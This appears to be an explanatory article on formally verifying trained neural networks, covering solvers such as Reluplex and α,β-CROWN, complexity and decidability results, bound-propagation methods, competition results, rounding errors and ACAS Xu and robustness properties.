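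Katz and colleagues tested general-purpose solvers on two networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. They set eight simple problems, each of which had a solution, and allowed four hours per problem. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three within about a second but ran out of time on the other five. Its logs showed that the three it solved were those where it could avoid splitting the problem into cases.

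Their own solver, Reluplex, answered all eight, in between 2 and 93 seconds. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which starts from trial values and repeatedly repairs those that violate a limit. Reluplex also allows trial values in which a ReLU's output doesn't match its input. If they give a neuron an input of −2 and an output of 0.5, the solver changes one of the two numbers and continues. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. It also calculates limits on each variable, which often show that a ReLU can only be on, or only off. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, no others needed splitting.

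The speed comes partly from floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every number to a fixed number of digits. Reluplex measures the accumulated rounding error and restores its equations when the error exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. The algorithm is sound in exact arithmetic, but the implementation they tested was not a sound verifier by the strict definition.

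### What NP-completeness means here

A better solver can avoid many cases, but there is evidence that no solver can do so on every network. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in NP. One example is whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete question, or proved that none exists.

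Katz and colleagues claimed that ReLU verification is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input to a given ReLU network satisfies every linear inequality in a list of constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. In verification, a "yes" answer means that a counterexample exists.

To show that the question is hard, they translated logic puzzles into networks. In these puzzles, called 3-SAT, every clause joins three statements with "or", and the task is to make all the clauses true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes "or":

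1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This equals 1 if at least one q is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network computes this value for every clause and adds up the results. If there are 20 clauses, an input that produces a total of 20 solves the puzzle. A verifier that could quickly determine whether any input produces that total could therefore be used to solve the puzzle quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found two flaws in this proof. One concerned inputs between 0 and 1. The clauses "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A" contradict each other, but with A = 0.5 the network gives 1 for both. Katz and colleagues had added neurons to exclude such inputs, but these let 0.5 through. Sälzer and Lange replaced them with

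ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. It is the two-neuron network from the worked example, with the input and the output each shifted by ½.

The other flaw was in the certificate. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself, which is a list of real numbers, but they gave no argument that these numbers could be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on or off. This leaves only one linear program to solve. The same argument shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Their repairs confirm the original claim.

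They also showed that the question stays NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves that the question is in NP for every piecewise linear activation function (one made of straight segments, like ReLU), and that it remains NP-hard when every neuron uses ReLU.

These results concern the worst case over all networks and properties. They do not imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify, and the networks that encode logic puzzles are very different from a pedestrian detector. A false property always has a short refutation, but nobody knows whether every true one has a short proof. Hard cases also arise in practice. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report considerable progress in the efficiency of complete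 verifiers, but write that solving challenging properties within a reasonable computing budget often remains infeasible.

### Why Rice's theorem does not apply

The halting problem and Rice's theorem, which people sometimes also cite as reasons why nobody can verify neural networks, both depend on programs that may run for an unlimited time. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Its usual proof constructs a program that first simulates another one and has the property in question only if that simulation ends.

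A fixed feed-forward network cannot do this, because it carries out the same finite list of additions, multiplications and ReLUs for every input and then stops. Bollig's decidability proof uses this fact to translate the network into a formula of linear real arithmetic, a logic that combines linear inequalities using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". An algorithm can determine whether any statement in this logic is true or false.

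A camera can produce only a finite number of images, so a computer could in principle run the network on all of them. This would take far too long to be practical, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem is about what no algorithm can do in any amount of time.

Even for ordinary code, the theorem is weaker than people tend to assume. It did not stop anyone from proving `nearest` correct.

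Undecidability can return when a network's computation has no fixed length. A recurrent network reads a sequence of any length and carries a memory from one item to the next. Bollig's notes include a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether it accepts any input at all. The proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a memory of D numbers with k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states. An algorithm can search a finite set of states. A car also runs its detector in a loop, and each steering decision changes the next image, so decidability for one image doesn't settle questions about a whole journey.

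### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, also read sequences. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on information from the others. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether a given transformer accepts any input at all, a question that most verification tasks contain in some form. They considered encoders, which read a whole sequence and return one answer. The results depend on what the inputs and the arithmetic may look like:

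- With no limit on length, the question is undecidable for a class of encoders that theorists commonly study. It remains undecidable if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the input length.
- With a limit on length, the question is decidable for every class of computable encoders. For classes at least as expressive as the undecidable one, it is NP-complete if the limit is written out as a row of marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary, where a few digits allow an enormous length.
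- With a fixed number of bits per value, the question is decidable even for inputs of any length. But it is NEXPTIME-hard if the encoder may represent positions in arbitrary ways.

NEXPTIME is defined like NP, but with exponential time in place of polynomial time. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas NP-complete problems are only widely believed to have none.

Bergsträßer and colleagues proved a still higher bound for transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. They showed that a small transformer can count to 2^(2^N), where N grows with the size of the transformer. The shortest input it accepts can therefore be doubly exponentially long, and finding it by trying inputs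 in order of length would take impractically long.

These results matter more for text than for camera images. A vision transformer cuts each image into a fixed number of patches, so its input length is fixed and the question is decidable. The undecidability result also does not rule out sound but incomplete verifiers, which may return "unknown".

### Can researchers recover the structure?

The argument from missing structure holds only if nobody can find structure in the weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for it by trying to work out a network's procedure from its weights. If they succeed, a prover could follow that procedure as it follows the steps of `nearest`.

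In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to output the largest of a few numbers, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but is the longest. Shorter proofs used an account of how the weights find the largest number, and a more faithful account gave a tighter bound. The main difficulty was the part of the weights that the account left unexplained. A proof has to assume the worst case for each unexplained part, and these worst cases add up from one step to the next.

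This is the best support for the reply, because understanding the model shortened the proofs. But the task was computing a maximum, which has a complete specification and a three-neuron solution that people can write by hand. Nobody has a comparable account of how a detector recognises a pedestrian.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits in image networks. A circuit is a part of a network that accounts for its behaviour on some task. To test a candidate circuit, researchers set everything outside it to a constant such as zero and compare the result with the full network, usually on sample images. Hadad and colleagues instead used a verifier to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance for every image in a small neighbourhood of the samples. They joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input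 so that an ordinary verifier could do this. Their algorithm goes through the components one at a time and removes a component if the verifier can prove that the outputs will stay within the tolerance without it.

On a network that reads handwritten digits, circuits chosen by sampling averaged about 13 neurons, and only 19% of them stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood. The proved circuits averaged about 16 neurons, and all of them stayed within it. A sampled circuit took 0.3 seconds to find and a proved one about ten minutes. On a classifier for German traffic signs, 28% of the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance, and a proved one took about 17 minutes to find.

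So sampling is a poor guide to whether a circuit is right, even very close to the samples. The proof shows that 16 neurons behave like the full network near three images of the same digit, but it doesn't explain what those neurons mean. The method also doesn't reduce the computation needed for verification, because it runs the verifier again for every component it tries to remove.

The digit network has 31 neurons and 10,479 parameters (weights and biases). The traffic-sign network is the largest of the four that Hadad and colleagues tested, with about 273,000 parameters according to the layer sizes they list. They write that current verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models, and their method cannot handle a network that is too large for the verifier.

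## Abstract interpretation applied to trained weights

Verifiers that split a network into cases run out of time when too many ReLUs could be either on or off. The tools that handle the largest networks today first compute bounds on every neuron that hold for all allowed inputs, which takes less computation. They split into cases only where those bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds. The method of computing bounds comes from abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for ordinary programs.

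### Running a program on sets of values

Abstract interpretation runs a program on whole sets of values at once. The sets may be slightly too large, but they include every value the program could produce. The designer of an analyser first chooses a domain, the family of sets that the analyser can store. Intervals are the simplest domain. Each kind of instruction then needs a rule that takes a set containing every possible value before the instruction and returns a set containing every possible value after it. At an "if", the analyser follows both branches and takes a set that covers both results.

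Loops need an extra rule, called widening. In the function `nearest`, the counter i starts at 1 and grows by 1 on each pass. An analyser that uses intervals finds that i lies between 1 and 1, then 1 and 2, then 1 and 3. Without widening, it would never finish, because the list can have any length. When an end of the interval keeps growing, widening replaces it with infinity, which here gives the interval from 1 upwards. Adding 1 to any number in that interval gives another number in it, so further passes change nothing and the analyser can stop. This interval is imprecise, but it proves that the program never reads the list at a negative position.

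The method is sound but incomplete, because the extra values in a set can cause false alarms. Engineers reduce these by choosing domains that suit the program. Astrée is an analyser of this type. In 2003 its developers used it to prove that the Airbus A340's flight-control software, about 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors such as division by zero.

### Errors that grow from layer to layer

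Analyzing a feed-forward network doesn't require widening, because the network has no loops, or the domains that track memory and array positions. Two rules are enough, one for weighted sums and one for ReLUs. The lowest value of b + a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ comes from taking the lower end of the interval for each input with a positive weight and the upper end for each input with a negative weight. The opposite choice gives the highest value. A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). This method is called interval bound propagation, and it takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

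Each rule is exact if a neuron's inputs vary independently. In the later layers they don't, because they all depend on the same image. The two-neuron network from before computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Bounding each ReLU separately puts y between 0 and 2, although the true range is 0 to 1. Intervals can't prove y ≤ 1.5 here, because they don't capture the fact that the two neurons can never both output 1.

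*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example without any ReLUs. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Then y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic bounds y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2 each, so it bounds their sum between −4 and 4, twice the true width. If ten layers in a row repeat this sum and difference, the true range of each output is −32 to 32, but interval arithmetic gives −1,024 to 1,024.

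The effect also shows up in trained networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided a verifier's work between two graphics processors, they had to use intervals for some layers instead of tighter bounds. This made no difference on a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons. With four layers, the final bounds changed by up to 5.6, and with six layers by up to 792.

Variables in ordinary code also depend on one another, but most instructions combine only a few of them, and an engineer who sees that i < n matters can pick an abstract domain that records it. A neuron may combine thousands of interdependent values, and nobody knows which relations between them matter.

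### Splitting, zonotopes and linear bounds

Splitting the inputs at x = 0 fixes the bound in the two-neuron example. In each half, one neuron always outputs 0, so intervals give y ≤ 1. Splitting works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but an image has thousands, and halving the range of each would produce more pieces than any computer could check.

Zonotopes avoid the split by recording how values depend on one another. A zonotope writes each value as a sum of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. Call the first unknown e and set x = e. Since a ReLU is not linear, the analyser encloses it in a slanted band, here between x/2 and (x + 1)/2, and adds a new unknown for the position inside the band:

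h₁ = e/2 + 1/4 + p/4

h₂ = −e/2 + 1/4 + q/4

The terms with e cancel in the sum, leaving y = 1/2 + p/4 + q/4. This gives the exact range of y, from 0 to 1. However, the band allows h₁ to be as low as −1/2, which no ReLU can output. In 2018 Timon Gehr, Matthew Mirman and colleagues at ETH Zurich used zonotopes in AI2, an early verifier for convolutional image classifiers.

Linear bound propagation instead keeps one linear function below each neuron and one above it. Suppose a ReLU's weighted sum z can be anything from l to u, with l negative and u positive. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

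ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both neurons, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When these bounds are added, x cancels, giving y ≤ 1. In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and replaces each neuron with its bound in terms of the previous layer, until only the inputs remain. Terms can then cancel across many layers.

The lower bound ReLU(z) ≥ cz holds for every c between 0 and 1, and the choice of c affects the result. Setting c = 1 for h₁ and c = 0 for h₂ gives y ≥ x, which guarantees only y ≥ −1. Using the same c for both neurons cancels x and gives y ≥ 0. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), two closely related methods, choose c by a fixed rule. A later version, α-CROWN, improves each c in small steps, much as training improves weights.

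Branch and bound combines linear bounds with case splitting. If the bounds do not settle the property, the verifier picks a ReLU that could be on or off and treats the two cases separately. In each case that ReLU is linear, so the bounds tighten. The verifier discards the pieces it has proved and splits the rest again, until none remain or it finds a counterexample. The worst case is still 2ⁿ pieces. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, builds the condition behind each split into the bound calculation, so it does not have to solve a linear program for each piece, and a graphics processor can bound thousands of pieces at the same time. Memory then becomes a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone.

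### What bounds cannot prove without splitting

Interval analysis can be more accurate than the example suggests if the network can be chosen freely. In 2020, Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved that such a ReLU network exists for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region and every tolerance δ > 0. On every box of inputs in the region, interval analysis of the network gives lower and upper bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum. The proof does not provide a way to train such a network.

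The same three researchers later proved two limits:

- There is a set of just three labelled points such that, for every network that classifies them, interval analysis fails to prove some consistent robustness requirement about those points.
- For every radius α below 1, there is a finite set of labelled points, separated by a distance of 2, that defeats all ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For none of these networks can interval analysis prove that every input within α of a point receives that point's label.

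These limits do not contradict the 2020 theorem, which fixes the tolerance before choosing the network and allows as many layers as necessary.

Linear bounds can be loose even when each ReLU is bounded as tightly as a convex region allows. The tightest convex region around the graph of one ReLU is a triangle with the sides h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Bollig's three-neuron network computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). When both inputs are between 0 and 1, the last two terms equal x₂ exactly, but the first ReLU can be on or off, and the triangle allows it to be as large as (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The bound on the output is then (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. Splitting the first ReLU into its two cases gives the exact maximum, because the output is x₁ in one case and x₂ in the other.

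Choosing different weights cannot fully avoid the problem. The maximum of two numbers takes two lines of code to compute, but Baader, Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues proved in 2024 that no finite ReLU network that computes it gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box of inputs.

In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues measured the effect on trained image classifiers, using more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that the triangles allow. These bounds did little to reduce the number of images that faster methods could not prove safe and attacks could not break. Most of the weakness therefore came from treating neurons one at a time, and better optimisation would not have removed it.

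### Training networks that are easy to verify

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the algorithm computes bounds on the outputs for a small neighbourhood of each training image and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error that the bounds allow. This favours weights that keep the bounds narrow.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for six such networks. Four sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, and two sort small photographs from TinyImageNet into 200. In the table, "permitted change" is the most that each colour value may change, on a scale from 0 to 255. "Proved" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the answer.

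| Images | Permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Proved | No answer after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

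Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Protecting them against changes of 8 steps, which people barely notice, lowers their accuracy by almost 40 percentage points, and the verifier still can't produce a proof for nearly two thirds of the images. A detector that lost this much accuracy would be more dangerous on the road than the unproved one it replaced.

The first two rows also show that slow proofs make the networks hard to compare. The wide network has a lower proved share than the standard network, but it also has more unfinished proofs. If every unfinished proof succeeded, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard network 72.6%, so nobody can tell from these figures which is more robust.

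### What the competition tools have proved

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance has a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit, and the organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and thirteen took part in 2026. α,β-CROWN won both years. In the 2026 main track, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

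Vibecheck came second in 2026, with 3,108 instances settled. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT, a French tool based on zonotopes, came third.

One entrant, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample, tries linear bounds once, and then stops. It proved 544 instances, against 1,982 for the winner. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of splitting, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed the instances that simple linear bounds could prove, and because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

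These are the winner's results on six of the 2026 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
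| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The collision-avoidance networks come from the prototype on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. When researchers first tried to verify them, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

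No tool proved any of the traffic-sign instances in either year, usually because the network does misread the sign after a permitted change to the image. The winner found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 instances in 2025 and for 36 in 2026. These networks round their weights to 1 or −1 so that they run on cheap hardware, and the benchmark's designers allowed fairly large changes to the images.

Another benchmark, closer to pedestrian detection, uses a version of the object detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller main network and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove is that, under any small change to the image, at least one of the detector's boxes still predicts the same object with enough confidence. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 instances. A detector with this property could still stop detecting a second person in the same picture.

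### Why 138 million parameters can be easier than 70,000

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The table's entry for VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters, therefore doesn't show that verifiers can handle networks of that size in general. A larger weight matrix takes more memory and arithmetic but adds no cases to check, because cases come from ReLUs that the permitted changes could switch on or off. If a neuron's weighted sum is 3 on the original photograph and the permitted changes can move it by at most 0.2, the neuron stays on and the verifier can treat it as linear.

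VGG16 has about 13.5 million ReLUs, and the proofs probably succeed because the permitted changes switch almost none of them on or off. Some of the 18 instances allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow a bounded change to all 150,528 colour values. The proofs cover only these permitted changes to at most 18 photographs. None covers a pedestrian taking one step or a cloud moving in front of the sun, which alters thousands of colour values by large amounts at once. On a new random selection of instances in 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 17 and refuted one.

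The vision transformers have roughly one two-thousandth as many parameters, yet the winner left 77 of 200 instances unresolved. The designers had already made these transformers easier to verify. The networks have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of their test images correctly. Each of an image's 3,072 colour values may change by one step in 255.

Attention is the main added difficulty because it multiplies values that both depend on the image, and bounds on products are loose. For example, if a lies between −1 and 1, then a × a lies between 0 and 1, but the interval rule for products gives −1 to 1. The designers had removed both the instances that simple bounds could prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample, so the 123 proofs are not a success rate for ordinary images. The best result in 2025 was 125 proofs.

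### Verifiers that report false proofs

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances in 2026. That result deserves caution because ACT proved only 35 instances on the CIFAR-100 photographs, where the winner proved 127, and because the competition cannot check a claimed proof directly. It accepts the claim unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the designers had removed the transformer instances with easily found counterexamples.

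The α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark called SoundnessBench, with hidden counterexamples, to catch false proofs. In the 2025 version every instance had a counterexample, so any reported proof was wrong. The tools NeuralSAT and CORA reported 12 and 18 proofs, respectively. The α,β-CROWN team, tested on its own benchmark, found counterexamples for all 50 instances.

The 2025 results for CIFAR-100 also contain a contradiction. Of the 200 instances, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 and α,β-CROWN produced counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 instances must have had both. The organisers counted 19 of NNV's results as wrong under one of the two scoring rules that Kaulen and colleagues applied. NNV's developers had added a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, to cope with large networks.

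In the 2026 main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had the most such results, with 955, and its author traced many of them to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

A program that implements a sound method may itself be unsound. CompCert avoids this problem with a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

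### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even a verifier without bugs may prove a property of a function that differs from the one the computer runs. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Different processors add the terms of a neuron's weighted sum in different orders, so the same network can return slightly different answers on different machines.

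Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that rounding can break a property that is easy to prove on paper. Some networks use SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), in place of ReLU. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for an x roughly three millionths larger.

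A difference of that size matters only when a proof has almost no margin. If a verifier shows that the score for "pedestrian" exceeds every other score by 0.5, an error in the seventh decimal place changes nothing. But many verifiers stop as soon as they prove that the margin is positive. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this in 2021 by finding images that a network misclassified even though a complete verifier had declared the region around them safe.

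Rounding also affects counterexamples. In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP found some that violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Earlier competitions had allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification's constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance. But a tolerance on the inputs enlarges the set of inputs, and a property that is true of the original set may be false of the larger one, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. Since 2026 the input of a counterexample has had to satisfy the precondition exactly. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample against another tool's proof.

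A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers promise this soundness when the tool runs on an ordinary processor, but not on a graphics processor. Rounding in the network needs separate treatment, especially since manufacturers often convert weights to shorter formats to save time and energy. One common 8-bit format has only eight values from 1 up to, but not including, 2, so conversion can change the weights, and a proof about the original weights does not carry over to the converted ones.

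The most direct solution is to verify the code that the computer will run. Manino and colleagues tested whether existing tools for ordinary C programs can do this. They wrote 912 test programs, from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and established the right answer to each in advance, for instance by trying every input. On average, eight leading software verifiers gave the correct answer in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and no verdict in the other 86%, so about one in five of the verdicts they reached was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference.

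## What can be stated: aircraft advisories and local robustness

Verifiers do prove properties of trained networks, so somebody has managed to state those properties. Cordeiro and colleagues sort them into three categories:

- Domain-specific properties rely on what the inputs and outputs mean. They usually restrict each one to a range of values.
- Geometric properties rely only on distances between inputs, whatever the inputs show. Local robustness is the best-known example.
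- Hyper-properties have to hold for any input at all, including inputs far from the data. Global robustness belongs here.

An engineer can write down any of these properties without a formula for "pedestrian". Each category of property implies something different about pedestrians.

### Aircraft advisories

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on what is now the oldest benchmark in the field, a set of networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu. This system advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. For the prototype, researchers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

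Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine options) determine which of the 45 networks runs. Each network outputs scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

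Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its precondition P is a range for each input:

| Input | Range | In other units |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | 457 to 549 metres |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | within 3.4° of straight ahead |
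| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's | at least 3.10 radians | 177.6° to 180° |
| Aircraft's speed | at least 980 feet per second | 299 metres per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second | 293 metres per second |

The postcondition Q is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this property for all 42 networks they tried it on, in just under eight hours of computing time. They left out the three networks that run when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or longer.

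The property is weaker than its description suggests. Headings run from −3.14 to 3.14 radians, so an intruder pointing 2° to one side of head-on has a heading of about 3.11, while one pointing 2° to the other side has a heading of about −3.11 and falls outside the precondition. Any of the four turns satisfies the postcondition. When the property applies, a collision is also nearly unavoidable. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. An engineer can find all these gaps by reading the numbers in the property and close them by changing those numbers.

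Six of the ten properties held on every network tested. Another held on 41 of 45 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the rest. It also ran out of time on property 7, under which a network should never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. The two properties that failed did so for different reasons:

- Property 8 failed on the one network it applied to. The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and Katz and colleagues write that retraining will address it.
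- Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is more than 10 miles away and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn that is no longer needed. The engineers had written down something they did not really require.

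The ACAS Xu properties could be written because every input already has a physical meaning. As Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out, the network receives the intruder's position as a number, which bypasses the problem of perception. ACAS Xu therefore corresponds to the part of the car's software that avoids pedestrians already on the detector's list. None of the ten preconditions covers an intruder that the aircraft's sensors miss. The networks could also be compared with a lookup table, but nobody has a table that gives the right answer for every camera image.

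Even with perfect sensors, satisfying the ten properties does not guarantee collision avoidance, because each property concerns a single output, whereas a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole series. They assumed exact sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of cases, and worked backwards from every state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. If a chain of advisories led back to a state outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

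Bak and Tran usually found a real collision course in less than a minute. In one, the intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path, but the system turns the aircraft back into that path. Random testing seldom finds such cases. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, they found an average of 17 collisions per batch when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only about one collision in every 14 batches when the aircraft started at different altitudes. They proved the version with rounded inputs safe for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but found another collision at 964.

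### Local robustness

A camera image has no inputs like "distance to the intruder", so researchers use a property that needs no meanings. Let x₀ be a photograph, written as a list of pixel values, and let ε be a small number. A classifier f is locally robust at x₀ if

for every x: if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then f(x) = f(x₀)

The images x that meet the condition form the neighbourhood of x₀. Other versions measure distance differently, for instance by counting the changed pixels.

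Suppose a toy detector receives an image of four pixels, with brightness 200 and 40 in the top row and 190 and 60 in the bottom row. It adds the left column, subtracts the right column and outputs "pedestrian" if the result is more than 250. Here the result is 200 + 190 − 40 − 60 = 290. With ε = 8, the worst change darkens both left pixels by 8 and brightens both right pixels by 8. The result is then 258, so the output stays the same and the detector is robust at this image. With ε = 12, the worst result is 242, so the detector is not robust there.

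For ε = 8, the proof covers 17⁴ = 83,521 images. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, it would cover up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, which is only about one in 10³⁶¹⁸ of all images of that size. It leaves out nearly everything that happens on a road. For example, if the bright column in the toy image moves one pixel to the right, the top right value rises by 160, from 40 to 200, which is twenty times the limit.

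Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured how much of the real data such neighbourhoods cover, using MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The provable neighbourhoods of the training images contained none of the test images. For one training image of a 1, they found an altered version at distance 0.2 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) that the network classified as an 8. So no larger neighbourhood of that image can be proved, and the nearest test image is much further away.

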